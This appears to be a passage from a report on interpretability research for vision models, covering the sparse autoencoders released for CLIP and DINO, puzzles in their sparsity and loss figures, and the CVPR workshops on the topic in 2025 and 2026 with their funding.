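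Researchers judge an SAE partly by L0, the average number of active latents per token, and partly by explained variance, the share of the variation among activations that its reconstructions capture. An SAE that may use more latents can reconstruct more, so lowering L0 tends to lower explained variance. Kempner Institute's *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* compares five ways of learning a dictionary on CLIP and three similar models. The three kinds of SAE gave the best combinations of sparsity and reconstruction, with batch top-K slightly ahead. Batch top-K limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated picture can use more latents than a plain one.

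Researchers can also use a trained SAE to run experiments on a model. They set one latent to zero, decode the result and put it back into the model. This removes a single candidate concept, whereas zeroing a neuron might remove several. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) suppressed latents for blond hair in CLIP, which made the model better at classifying the gender of people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

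### What Prisma released

Prisma's SAEs have 64 latents for every number in the activation. A base-size vision transformer has activations of 768 numbers, so each SAE has 768 × 64 = 49,152 latents. The encoder and decoder each need 768 × 49,152 weights, about 75.5 million in total, and the offsets add 49,920 numbers. At four bytes per number, the file is about 302 megabytes. The twelve blocks of a base-size vision transformer contain about 85 million weights, so a Prisma SAE for a single point in the model is nearly as large as the model itself. The Ohio State group's SAE for DINOv2, a successor to DINO, has half as many latents, and the file in OSU NLP Group's *SAE_DINOv2_24K_ViT-B-14_IN1K* is 151 megabytes, which matches the same calculation.

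The Prisma team trained its SAEs on ImageNet-1k, the usual version of ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs. It reported training for one epoch, or a single pass through the data, and compared runs with different learning rates and L1 coefficients. The learning rate sets how far each update changes the weights. If the L1 coefficient is too high, many latents never become active, and if it is too low, the description isn't sparse. Anyone who uses the finished weights avoids repeating these runs, including the unsuccessful ones.

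The suite covers CLIP-B/32, the base-size CLIP with patches of 32 × 32 pixels, and the base-size DINO. The CLIP model is an open reproduction trained on DataComp, a public collection of captioned web images, rather than OpenAI's original. Prisma lists SAEs for the residual stream after a block and for the output of the MLP layer. Some apply to every token, others only to the image patches or only to the CLS token. An SAE for the CLS token can indicate what a photograph shows but not where. A researcher can use an SAE for the patches to map a latent onto the picture, which was also the purpose of PatchSAE, an SAE for CLIP that Lim, Choi and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

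Downloading a pretrained SAE saves the time needed to train it. One of the files, *CLIP Sparse Autoencoder Checkpoint*, contains a top-K SAE for the CLS token after the last block of CLIP-B/32. According to its description, training took 17,866 seconds, or about five hours. The SAE has 64 active latents for each image and no dead ones (latents that are never active), and its explained variance is 84 per cent. If all 80 SAEs in the suite took as long, training them would take about 400 hours of computing, not counting the sweeps.

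The same description records 110 million training images, which would be about 86 passes through ImageNet rather than one. A second file, for block 9, records 123 million, or about 96 passes. The team may have trained the SAEs for the CLS token for longer because each pass gives them only one activation per photograph, while an SAE for all tokens gets 50 per photograph, or about 64 million per pass. Anyone reproducing the files should follow the individual descriptions rather than the general recipe, although the descriptions may include settings that had no effect. The one for the last block lists an L1 coefficient of 0.3 and an L1 loss of zero, which suggests that the coefficient is a leftover setting that the top-K method ignored.

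Joseph began uploading SAEs for CLIP around June 2024, when Prisma's *sae_clip* repository was set up. The team's paper followed ten months later. By late 2025 Prisma had 372 models on Hugging Face, including small vision transformers as well as SAEs.

### Why so many latents are active

The team's first surprising result was how many latents its SAEs used. An average patch in CLIP-B/32 activates about 500 latents or more, compared with between 12 and 74 for an average token in SAEs for GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model. Both models' activations are 768 numbers long, so vector length can't explain the gap.

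Five hundred active latents per patch is only one per cent of the dictionary, but an image with 49 patches would have some 24,500 for a person to interpret. The description is also not much shorter than the original, because it replaces 768 numbers with about 500 and a list of the latents they belong to. Sparsity also seems to affect the quality of the latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach et al. (2025) built a benchmark from a large study of human judgements and found that sparsity and a wide dictionary did most to make individual latents respond to one thing.

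One of the Prisma team's explanations is that a vision transformer divides its information among fewer tokens. GPT-2 Small can process up to 1,024 tokens at once, about 20 times as many as CLIP-B/32's 50. Dividing 500 latents by 20 gives 25, which is within the range for GPT-2.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because there is no independent reason to divide by 20. Doing so compares the total for a photograph with the total for the longest text GPT-2 can read, roughly 750 words, as if the two contained the same amount of information. A comparison with a 100-token paragraph would give a ratio of 2 and a corrected figure of 250, which is still far above the language range.

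GPT-2's attention poses another problem for this explanation. Its tokens receive nothing from later ones, so the first 50 tokens of a text have the same activations, and the same active latents, whether the text stops there or continues to 1,024. A shorter text therefore doesn't activate more latents per token, though the division might suggest it would. The explanation could still hold in a different form if CLIP learned during training to pack more into each token because it never had more than 50.

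That version predicts that cutting the same photograph into more patches should reduce the number of latents each patch needs. Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal's *CLIP-Scope* covers a larger model, CLIP-L/14, whose smaller patches give 257 tokens, so the prediction would be about 500 × 50 / 257 ≈ 97 latents per token. *CLIP-Scope* uses top-K to fix the number at 32, and reports explained variance of 64 to 76 per cent for the six layers it covers, which range from 2 to 17. So 32 latents are not enough for a close reconstruction, but these figures don't show whether 97 would be enough or whether it would take 500. A better test would use the same recipe on CLIP-B/32 and CLIP-B/16, which have activations of equal length but 50 and 197 tokens, and compare L0 at the same explained variance. If the explanation is right, L0 for CLIP-B/16 should be about a quarter of that for CLIP-B/32.

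A few dozen SAE latents capture most of the variation in vectors that each represent a whole image. This is also evidence against a simple link between how much of a picture a token covers and how many latents it needs.

| SAE | What it reads | L0 | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisma, CLIP-B/32, last block | CLS token | 64 | 84% |
| Hugo Fry, CLIP-L/14, late layer | CLS token | 26 | 86% |
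| Gytis Daujotas, second SAE | CLIP's final image vector | about 60 | 65% |
| CLIP-Scope, layers 2 to 17 | All 257 tokens | 32 | 64–76% |

These figures come from different models and image sets, so small differences between the rows mean little. They do show that L0 depends on which tokens an SAE encodes and how much reconstruction error its developers accept, so an L0 of 500 is not a fixed property of vision. A comparison between vision and language that doesn't hold reconstruction quality constant may partly measure the choice of L1 coefficient.

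Patches may still need more latents than words do, for two plausible reasons. A patch can show part of an animal, its shadow, some grass and a blurred fence, whereas a text token is usually a word or part of one. People have also already sorted the world into words in the text that language models are trained on, but nobody has done that for pixels.

L0 is an average, and the number of active latents can vary widely between images. Fry trained a smaller SAE with 16,384 latents that also had an L0 of about 26, and found one photograph that activated 6,458 of them, or 39 per cent. Most latents in his SAEs belonged to a large cluster that activated rarely and apparently at random, and their encoder directions were almost the same. He took the cluster to represent a single feature, although L0 counts each of its latents separately.

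### When the reconstruction lowers the loss

Researchers can check whether an SAE keeps the information a model needs by inserting its reconstruction into the model. They replace the activation x with x̂, let the remaining layers run as usual and measure the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. They often compare the result with the loss after setting the activation to zero:

share recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original).

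A perfect reconstruction gives a share of 1. The Prisma team found that some of its SAEs had a share above 1 because their reconstructions lowered the loss below that of the untouched model. This is unexpected, since every SAE leaves something out, which should put the share slightly below 1. With invented losses of 7.0 for the zeroed activation, 2.0 for the original and 1.9 for the reconstruction, the share is (7.0 − 1.9) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 1.02.

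Fry had found the same effect a year earlier with his SAE for the CLS token of CLIP-L/14. Measuring CLIP's loss requires text as well as images, so he made captions by putting "A photo of a" before each ImageNet label. CLIP matched the images to these captions better with the SAE inserted than without it. The improvement, which Fry said he couldn't explain, appeared within the first 40,000 training examples.

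A reader of Fry's results suggested that the cause was the difference between CLIP's training images and the images Fry used, and Fry agreed. CLIP learned from a huge collection of web images, and its activations contain information useful for those. An SAE trained on ImageNet learns only the variation found in ImageNet, so its reconstruction leaves out much of the other information. The missing information is mostly noise when matching ImageNet photographs to ImageNet labels.

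If that is right, the effect should disappear when researchers both train the SAE and measure the loss on the kind of data the model was trained on. The explanation fits Prisma's CLIP SAEs, which also combine a model trained on web images with an SAE trained on ImageNet. It would not apply to a model trained on ImageNet. Daujotas's results offer some indirect support. His second SAE, trained on five million web images, explained less of the variance than his first, which was trained on ImageNet. He thought the web images were probably more varied and harder to compress.

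A lower loss therefore does not prove that an SAE describes the model better. The reconstruction may have removed something CLIP uses on other pictures, and a researcher who studied only the latents would never see what was missing. The reconstruction can also blur distinctions within ImageNet. Fry noticed that his dog latents mixed many breeds, although 118 of the 1,000 categories are dogs, and he suspected that the SAE had trouble telling the breeds apart.

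### Other weights and libraries

Public SAEs for vision models existed before Prisma. Fry did his work in the winter of 2023–24 at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, with help from Joseph Bloom, who had written software for training SAEs on language models. Sukrut Rao and colleagues trained an SAE on CLIP at about the same time without knowing of Fry's work. Fry published a website, SAE Explorer, where visitors could browse the latents and try to guess a photograph from the ones it activated.

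His latents included ones for taxidermy, for rain and for animals eating other animals. The one for Italy responded to a photograph of a dog, apparently because a watermark contained a web address ending in ".it". He ran feature visualization on a few latents to check that such descriptions weren't coincidences among the top photographs. The picture for the tennis latent contained wrist bands, rackets and the letters ATP, the name of the men's professional tour. He had needed only about a million photographs and hardly any tuning. This surprised a researcher who worked on language models, because SAEs for those models used about a thousand times as much data.

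Daujotas published the first of his two SAEs in June 2024. He trained it on CLIP's final image vectors for 1.4 million photographs. In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, he reported that only 58,000 of its 163,000 latents were ever active. The post came with a website where visitors could strengthen or weaken latents and see how a generated picture changed. The weights are in gytdau's *clip-sae-128*, which has one file for the SAE and one for the code that defines it. His second SAE had half as many latents, 81,920, but about 60,600 of them were active, slightly more than in the first.

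CLIP-Scope took its name and approach from Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs for its Gemma language models. It has eight SAEs for different layers of CLIP-L/14, each trained on 1.2 billion tokens from 4.5 million images. Each SAE has 65,536 latents. The post gives the expansion factor as 16, but CLIP-L/14 activations have 1,024 dimensions, so the factor is actually 64, the same as Prisma's. The makers stressed that their findings were preliminary. Layer 20 did best in an automated test of how consistent the latents were, although most earlier work had used layer 22. Tokens at the edge of the picture were easier to reconstruct than those in the middle, probably because photographers tend to center their subjects.

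According to OSU NLP Group's *saev*, the library began as a copy of Fry's code, which had begun as a copy of Bloom's. Fry and the Ohio State group could thus adapt existing software for language models. In *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have to test their interpretation of a latent by changing the latent and watching how the model responds. They built two demonstrations for this, one on bird classification and one on segmentation.

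The three SAEs in OSU NLP Group's *SAE-V* collection cover a wider range of models than most releases. Two were trained on ImageNet, one for OpenAI's CLIP-B/16 and one for DINOv2. The third is for BioCLIP, a version of CLIP for biology, and was trained on a large set of wildlife photographs. The CLIP and DINOv2 SAEs have the same number of latents and were trained on the same images, so researchers can use them to compare a model trained with captions to one trained without them.

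Overcomplete is a library for training new SAEs. It offers four types of SAE and several older methods of breaking data into parts, and it works on any activations the user supplies. Fel's page lists no trained weights. The description of version 0.3.0 in Kempner Institute's *Overcomplete* recommends Prisma for caching activations from a vision transformer. One of the papers that used the library is about making SAE dictionaries more stable, which would reduce how much the latents differ between training runs.

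| Release | Vision models | What people can download | Signs of maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fry | CLIP-L/14 | Training code; latents on a website | The Ohio State group continued the code as saev |
| Daujotas | Final image vectors of a large CLIP | Two SAEs | First SAE uploaded on 21 June 2024 |
| CLIP-Scope | CLIP-L/14, eight layers | Eight SAEs and a Python package | Online by October 2024 |
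| saev | CLIP-B/16, DINOv2, BioCLIP | Three SAEs, training code and demonstrations | Weights from February 2025; still version 0.1.0 on PyPI in May 2026 |
| Prisma | CLIP-B/32 and DINO-B | More than 80 SAEs, with the library | An SAE updated on 25 June 2025 |
| Overcomplete | Any | Training library | Version 0.3.0, from October 2025 or later |

The date for Overcomplete is inferred from the upload of version 0.3.0, which was done with Python 3.14.0, released in October 2025. The page still listed two of its tutorials as coming later.

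An old date matters less for weights than for software, because a finished SAE has no bugs to fix and still fits the model it was trained on, but the surrounding code does age. In March 2026, a sample program in the saev documentation would have stopped with an error because it defined the image converter and the recording model under one pair of names and called them by another. A programmer could fix this in a minute, but a beginner might give up. In the documentation, the maintainers invite anyone who can't install the library to report the problem and promise to make installation easier, which suggests that upkeep depends on very few people.

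Many smaller releases are harder to use. In mid-2024 a Hugging Face user published a set of small SAEs in the repository *kdkang/clip_vit_sae*, with files of 18.9 megabytes, about a sixteenth the size of Prisma's. The weights page for the thesis *Decoding Bias in Vision-Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* lists the training data and the types of SAE but not the model, the layer or the number of latents, so users have to work those out from the code.

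Researchers also developed new SAE designs and applied SAEs to new kinds of model. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, introduced a nested SAE, extracted more than 120 concepts from CLIP and released its code. In *One-Step Is Enough*, Surkov et al. trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, which generates pictures from text in a single step. The same SAEs also worked on a slower model from the same family without further training. By switching latents on and off, the researchers could edit a picture while the model was generating it.

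By August 2026, researchers could also download SAEs for models that take in images and answer in text. OX-PIXL's *MMDiff* collection has 26 for Google's PaliGemma 2 and 32 for LLaVA-MORE, one for each layer of each model's language component. The group excluded image tokens from training so that it could compare the results with existing SAEs for the underlying language models. These SAEs can help researchers see what training on images changed in a language model, but they do not describe the vision transformer that supplies the image input.

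## Workshops at computer vision conferences

Hugo Fry and Sukrut Rao's group were both training sparse autoencoders on CLIP, and might have found this out at a meeting. In June 2025, eight researchers held a workshop called Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision (MIV) at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), one of the field's main annual conferences. In computer science, a workshop is a meeting attached to a larger conference. It usually lasts a day or half a day and has its own organisers, invited speakers and call for papers. Workshop papers tend to be shorter than main conference papers and often describe work at an earlier stage.

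### The case for a separate meeting

The organisers gave their reasons in a proposal on Manifund, a website where people post projects for donors to fund, and much of the text reads like their application to CVPR. They wrote that interpretability research was shifting towards language models and leaving a gap in understanding vision models. Interpretability workshops at machine-learning conferences were very popular but mostly about language. Computer vision conferences already had workshops on explainability, fairness and responsible design, but the organisers thought these did not focus on the computation inside a model. They knew of no earlier workshop on mechanistic interpretability at such a conference.

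Their example of a meeting dominated by language was the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024), held at ICML in Vienna on 27 July 2024. The example supports their point. Three of the five prize-winning papers have "language models" in the title, and none of the five titles mentions images. The Vienna organisers listed eleven discussion topics and named vision in only one, on how well findings from language models would generalise to vision, audio, video, protein folding and reinforcement learning. They accepted 93 papers but did not report how many were about vision, and five prize winners are too few to estimate the share.

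The contrast with explainability workshops is less clear-cut. The meetings the MIV organisers had in mind included Explainable AI for Computer Vision. Its 2026 edition, XAI4CV (2026), was intended to cover all of explainability research, including models designed to be interpretable from the start, which their builders do not treat as black boxes. But applicants for a workshop slot have a reason to emphasise such differences, because they have to show that their meeting would not duplicate another.

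In their proposal, the organisers called mechanistic interpretability "underutilized in computer vision", yet they cited what they called a plethora of work as evidence of its promise. Their reading list has 21 entries, going back to 2011, and seven of them have an organiser as first author. The organisers were already studying the insides of vision models but wanted more colleagues, and they wrote that the vision community was smaller than the language one.

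The organisers thought the difference in size came from the traditionally close link between language research and safety, since companies that build large language models commonly have to deal with safety problems. They expected the same concerns to reach vision as companies built it into large models and products. On this account, which differs from the Prisma team's, researchers studied the systems that people worried about, and a lack of software was at most a secondary obstacle. The two explanations are compatible, and the organisers did see a need for tools. They invited work on toolkits and planned a practical tutorial for beginners.

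### Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision, June 2025

Tamar Rott Shaham, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, was the primary organiser. The secondary organiser was Yossi Gandelsman, a doctoral student at Berkeley. Joseph had extended Gandelsman's CLIP segmentations to plain vision transformers. The other organisers were Joanna Materzyńska of MIT, Amil Dravid of Berkeley, Rohit Gandikota of Northeastern University, Ashkan Khakzar and Philip Torr of Oxford, and Eli Shechtman of Adobe. Each of the six junior organisers worked either with Torr or with a professor the group had lined up as a speaker or panellist. The meeting therefore grew out of a few established university laboratories, several of which had published on the inner workings of vision models before Prisma existed.

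The MIV workshop (2025) had two submission tracks. The proceedings track was for original work of up to four pages, which CVPR would publish. The non-proceedings track allowed eight pages and was open to papers already published elsewhere or due to appear at the main conference. Review was double-blind, with no rebuttal round.

The organisers' ten topics covered much more than circuits, so researchers who had never used the term "mechanistic interpretability" could have found a suitable one. The topics included visualising neurons and attention heads, comparing interpretability methods, editing models to reduce bias, and finding out whether different models learn similar representations. Others were describing visual features in language and studying how training data affects what a model learns.

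Sonia Joseph opened the day with a 50-minute tutorial on the Prisma library. Five invited speakers from Northeastern, Berkeley, MIT and the Weizmann Institute in Israel each had half an hour during the day. One of them, Aleksander Madry, was on leave from MIT to work at OpenAI. Six papers were presented in ten-minute spotlight talks, with time for questions, and there was a two-hour poster session over lunch. The tutorial took up 18 per cent of the 280 minutes set aside for the tutorial, invited talks and spotlights, which gave one library a prominent place in the programme.

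The organisers accepted 25 papers, including the Prisma paper. Eleven appear in CVPR's published collection, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* (2025), but the Prisma paper does not. Authors could submit work they had already published, so some of the 25 were probably not new research.

Joseph was an author of four of the 25 papers, and four of the eight organisers also had papers accepted. This overlap is normal for a young field, where the people willing to organise a meeting are often those who do the research, but it makes it hard to tell from the programme how many newcomers the meeting attracted.

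Attendance would be a better guide, but the workshop's website has no attendance or submission figures. The organisers moved the submission deadline from 1 to 10 March. Workshops often extend deadlines, so the change is weak evidence about demand either way.

### A grant for dinners

Neel Nanda, who by then led the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, recommended that the organisers apply for money on Manifund, a site that gives people called regrantors a budget to fund projects they choose. Nanda was a regrantor and gave the workshop $1,500.

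In a comment under the proposal, he wrote that he cared about having a thriving academic field. He considered workshops at top conferences a fairly effective way to help people form connections and start collaborations, and to introduce junior researchers to senior ones. He wrote that this workshop "will happen regardless", but he was happy to pay for extras such as dinners for the speakers, organisers and other notable people. Rott Shaham also commented that she thought a social dinner was important.

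Nanda's comment is strong evidence that the workshop did not depend on the grant. He expected the meeting to take place without it, and as the donor he had no obvious reason to play down what his money would achieve. At most, the grant added whatever came of the extra social events. Dinner conversations can lead to joint projects, but neither Nanda nor the organisers reported any that did, and the guests might have met anyway during a full day of talks.

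He gave more to software. According to Manifund, he donated $13,000 to keep TransformerLens going, almost nine times as much as he gave the workshop, and $6,800 to a group of projects that included SAELens, a library for training sparse autoencoders. He also gave $1,500 to a different interpretability workshop at ICML in 2025. He seems to have thought that workshops needed only a little extra money, while software needed funding to survive. This makes sense, because a conference provides rooms and the organisers work for free, whereas someone has to maintain a library all year round.

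A group of academics had already decided to hold the workshop, so it did not depend on his grant and was not an example of a donor creating a meeting and possibly steering research through it. The grant provides no evidence on whether the workshop changed what anyone studied.

### A second year under a new name

The workshop returned on 4 June 2026, again for a full day, as How Do Vision Models Work (HOW). CVPR named Rott Shaham and Dravid as organisers in its listing, *How Do Vision Models Work?* (2026). On the workshop's home page, the organisers called it a follow-up to MIV that would go beyond mechanistic analysis and use a wider range of scientific methods to study learning, representation and reasoning in vision models. They argued that large-scale training had made models' internal representations increasingly opaque, and that understanding them had become a central scientific problem.

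Despite its new name, the HOW workshop (2026) kept both submission tracks and all ten topics from the earlier call for papers, with almost the same wording. It added two more topics.

The first addition was compositionality and generalisation. A model generalises compositionally if it can combine familiar parts in a new way, for instance by drawing an astronaut on a horse after seeing astronauts and horses only separately. The organisers asked why vision models don't simply memorise their training data, and how image generators make new pictures instead of reproducing old ones. Tracing circuits in a trained network may answer part of this, but researchers may also need mathematical theory or experiments on training.

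The call's other new topic was what vision models can reveal about the human brain, particularly whether they learn circuits that correspond to the brain's. The subject had already come up at the 2025 meeting, where Michal Irani of the Weizmann Institute, who studies the relation between vision models and brain activity, was an invited speaker. That year the organisers also accepted a paper on predicting and controlling responses in the visual cortex.

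| | MIV, June 2025 | HOW, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Topics in the call for papers | 10 | 12 |
| Accepted papers | 25 | 23 |
| Papers in the CVPR proceedings | 11 | 11 |
| Spotlight talks | 6 | 4 |
| Poster boards | 30 | 12 |
| Subject of the 50-minute tutorial | Prisma | NDIF, the service behind NNsight |

The new name may be a sign of growth. The organisers kept every old topic, got a second full-day slot and opened the meeting to people who study vision models by other means. The new title would be less likely to put off, for example, a researcher in the theory of image generators who might not have considered a workshop on mechanistic interpretability.

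The wider scope has not yet produced a visibly larger meeting. The organisers accepted two fewer papers than the year before, and CVPR published the same number as before. The fall in poster boards from 30 to 12 is hard to interpret, because the number of boards may have depended on the space available. With 23 accepted papers, some presenters must have shared boards or stayed away. HOW has no public submission or attendance figures, so the audience may have grown even though the number of papers did not.

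The change may also have made the workshop less distinct. In 2024 the organisers had justified a separate meeting by distinguishing the study of internal mechanisms from explainability in general. Two years later the word "mechanistic" was no longer in the title, and CVPR listed HOW under "Explainable computer vision", next to the XAI4CV workshop. Paper titles suggest a similar shift, with six at MIV mentioning sparse autoencoders, compared with two at HOW. The CVPR category is weaker evidence than it seems, because a conference needs some heading for every workshop and may well have used a similar one for MIV.

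The general workshop also broadened its scope, though its organisers, unlike the vision group, kept the name. Before it met in December 2025 at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, they sent out Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025), which promised an "Expanded Scope" and welcomed any work that would help people understand models. The workshop had been open to outsiders from the beginning, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024) invited research that was not "traditional" mechanistic interpretability.

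HOW's scope widened while the number of papers stayed about the same, and its work became harder to distinguish from explainability research. This is a mixed result for anyone who hoped the workshop would establish mechanistic interpretability as a distinct specialty within computer vision. It matters less to people who mainly want vision researchers to study what happens inside their models, whatever they call it.

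The organisers kept the tutorial on tools. In 2026 Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman gave it on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which provides the shared servers for NNsight. His title was "Toward a Shared Stack for Vision Interpretability". The word "toward" suggests that NDIF's developers thought vision researchers still lacked a common stack, or set of programs that work together, more than two years after the Prisma announcement. The switch to NDIF also shows that the workshop was not tied to one library.

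In addition to the workshop, CVPR offered a tutorial on the subject that year, *Principled Interpretability in Vision Models*. Its abstract describes a fragmented field with many methods but no unified framework or standard way to evaluate them. The presenters planned to cover the analysis of trained networks, from single neurons to circuits, and models built to be interpretable, such as those that identify named concepts in an image and then base their answer on them. They also planned to discuss practical uses, including debugging and safety checks. Like the organisers of HOW, they treated mechanistic analysis as one part of a wider subject. The tutorial gave newcomers another introduction to the field, but its abstract suggests that researchers still lacked common standards despite sharing tools.

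### The general workshops, and meetings since June 2026

The meetings dominated by language-model research were much larger. Organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) reported that they received more than 140 submissions to the first edition, in Vienna, and accepted 93. MIV accepted about a quarter as many. The difference in new research was probably greater, since the Vienna organisers rejected work that had already been published and MIV did not. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's second edition, in San Diego on 7 December 2025, drew more than 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third.

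These meetings were open to vision research. The organisers decorated their San Diego website with pictures of curve detectors from the Circuits work and explained what the "beautiful rainbow flower things" were. Without a count of vision papers, it is unclear whether research on images was a small but steady part of the programme or mostly part of the field's history. A count for all three editions would also show whether MIV attracted new work on vision or drew it away from the general meetings.

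The Vienna organisers credited much of the field's growth to introductory material, coding tutorials for beginners and easy-to-use open software, and they asked how the field could stay welcoming to newcomers. Their view is close to the Prisma team's argument, and they had seen the growth at first hand. But Nanda was one of the organisers, and they planned a tutorial on his library, TransformerLens. They also didn't compare the effect of the tools with that of public excitement about language models.

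In announcing the 2024 Vienna workshop, its organisers called it "a lagging indicator" that the field was gaining legitimacy in universities, meaning a sign that appears after the change it reflects. MIV also fits that description. The first version of Prisma dates from 2023 and several vision autoencoders were public by the end of 2024, so there was already enough work to fill a day when MIV met in June 2025. A lagging indicator can still have effects of its own, and the organisers saw the Vienna meeting as a good opportunity to expand the field. Any effect of MIV on vision research would have to show up in work that began after it, and little of that could have been ready for the HOW deadline nine months later.

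*Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026) announced the general workshop's third edition for Seoul in July 2026. The organisers accepted papers at any stage, including work already accepted for the main conference, and did not publish proceedings. A four-page paper at MIV or HOW could count as a CVPR workshop publication, which may matter to a student in a vision lab. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned the programme around a debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches to interpretability.

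The next vision meeting on a related subject was the third workshop on explainable computer vision, held on 8 September in Malmö at the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV, 2026). Several of the workshop's organisers had presented papers at MIV or HOW. It is too early to know whether Rott Shaham and Dravid will return to CVPR with a workshop in 2027, or what it would be called.

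## The case that multimodal models and funding brought researchers back

The organisers of the 2025 vision workshop expected safety concerns to reach image models as companies built vision into their products. The same reasoning could also explain why researchers returned to vision models. In 2023 and 2024, leading AI systems began to handle images and video as well as text, while sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were producing striking results on language models. Researchers had a new reason to look inside vision models and a promising method to try, and some of them wrote software because they needed it. On this view, Prisma and the published SAEs resulted from the revival, and somebody else would have built something similar if Joseph had never started Prisma.

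Several researchers wrote that multimodal models, which handle more than one kind of data, made the work more important. No single source makes the full argument that these models and the success of SAEs brought people back, and that the tools followed. It is an inference from what the researchers wrote and when they wrote it.

### The reasons researchers gave

In March 2024, Joseph justified Prisma by pointing to the rapid release of multimodal models, including OpenAI's video generator Sora, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude 3. She wrote that interpretability and safety work had to keep pace with them. She expected artificial general intelligence to be multimodal, so she considered building up research on data other than text crucial for safety.

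The workshop organisers also wrote in their Manifund proposal that growing interest in multimodal models highlighted the need for interpretability tools that work across different kinds of data. They mentioned healthcare, autonomous driving and security too, but hospitals and carmakers were working with image models well before 2023, so those uses can't explain why interest rose when it did.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models*, a review on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, opens with GPT-4V, GPT-4o and LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures. It argues that such models have improved much faster than our understanding of them. It then covers methods familiar from language-model research, including activation patching, the logit lens and SAEs. Its writers knew of no SAE for a vision-language model at the time, but other groups have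 since built some.

The evidence about SAEs is mostly timing. Hugo Fry trained his SAE on CLIP in the winter after Anthropic's October 2023 results. The success on language very probably encouraged him, but he also had Joseph Bloom's software to adapt. Because he had the idea and the code at the same time, his case fits the tools account almost as well as this one.

Joseph's explanation also conflicts with the dates. Sora and Claude 3 came out in early 2024, but Prisma already existed in an earlier form in 2023. The new models may explain why she presented the project as she did, or why she found it more urgent, but not why she started it. Older multimodal models might explain that, since CLIP had been public since 2021.

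### The models researchers studied

If new products created the demand, researchers should have wanted to study those products or similar ones. Prisma's first release supported none of the three systems Joseph named. Their makers had not published the weights, so outsiders could not attach hooks to the models.

Joseph argued for Prisma by pointing to the new multimodal models, but she began with plain vision transformers and CLIP. She chose them largely because their architecture was so close to that of language models that many existing techniques carried over. Diffusion image generators seemed to her the obvious next step, but they build a picture by removing noise over many steps, and she thought they would require a larger conceptual leap. When a reader asked about other models, she replied that there was still a lot to do with CLIP and vision transformers, and that Prisma might expand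 to Flamingo, a vision-language model from DeepMind, "if there is demand".

A defender of the demand account could answer that vision transformers are parts of the newer systems. A model like LLaVA has a vision encoder (often a version of CLIP), a language model, and a connector that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can use. Research on the encoder is therefore research on the part that processes the image. The ICLR review urged researchers to study the encoder and the connector more. It noted, for instance, that CLIP works better than DINO as the encoder in such models, and that nobody had fully explained why.

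Other groups studied the whole system. According to the review, Basu and colleagues traced activations in LLaVA and concluded that it retrieves visual information in its first four layers, then collects a summary in the last of the image tokens. Neo and colleagues found that blocking attention from the image tokens to the last row of them had little effect, which is evidence against such a summary. They also found that the vectors at image positions gradually come to resemble those of words describing the same part of the picture.

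*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) used features of the language model to read the information that arrives through the connector. The connector's output matched the middle and late layers better than the early ones, even though it feeds into the first layer. The researchers suggested that this mismatch could help people design better vision-language models.

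These studies fit the demand account well, because the researchers chose the kind of model that people were beginning to use and asked how it combines pictures with words. Prisma's first release did not support LLaVA, so the library can't have made such experiments possible. But LLaVA's developers had published its weights. According to the review, most interpretability research on vision-language models used small models, with two or seven billion parameters. GPT-4o may have made researchers curious about how a model understands pictures, but they had to study models they could download.

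### The people and money behind Prisma

Joseph developed Prisma as a doctoral student in Blake Richards's laboratory at Mila, and the MATS training programme provided a second community. The other core contributors were Praneet Suresh, Rob Graham and Yash Vadi. Neel Nanda advised on applying the field's methods to images, and Joseph Bloom advised on building the code repository.

The money came mainly through the university. In the acknowledgements to her 2024 post, Joseph listed the funders of Richards's laboratory:

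- the Bank of Montreal;
- the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC), Canada's main public funder in those fields, through two grants and a fellowship;
- CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, through a chair in AI and a fellowship on learning in machines and brains;
- a Canada Excellence Research Chair, a federal award, held by Irina Rish.

South Park Commons, a community for technologists, also supported the work. Calcul Québec, the Digital Research Alliance of Canada and the chip company NVIDIA provided computing resources.

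This was broad support for a laboratory and the professors around it. An NSERC Discovery Grant, for example, pays for a professor's long-term research programme rather than one project. The reference numbers of the two NSERC grants contain the year 2020, and the fellowship's contains 2022, so NSERC almost certainly chose to support Richards before Prisma existed and could not have been responding to Sora or Claude 3. None of the listed funders was set up to pay for AI safety research, although safety was the main reason Joseph gave her readers.

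The funding seems to have let a student choose vision without pushing her towards it. The same grants could probably have supported her if she had chosen language models. She was still looking for money at the launch, when she invited readers to discuss funding for the project as open-source software. Nanda's later grant to the workshop paid for extras such as dinners. This record contains no evidence that a funder set out to revive vision interpretability and recruited people to do it.

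Joseph's background is a simpler explanation for her choice, and she might well have studied vision whatever the AI companies released. According to the biography in the Manifund proposal, she had worked at the Janelia research institute comparing the visual cortex of mice with neural networks, and her undergraduate thesis at Princeton was on predicting how the brain represents meaning.

### From the SAE community to Meta

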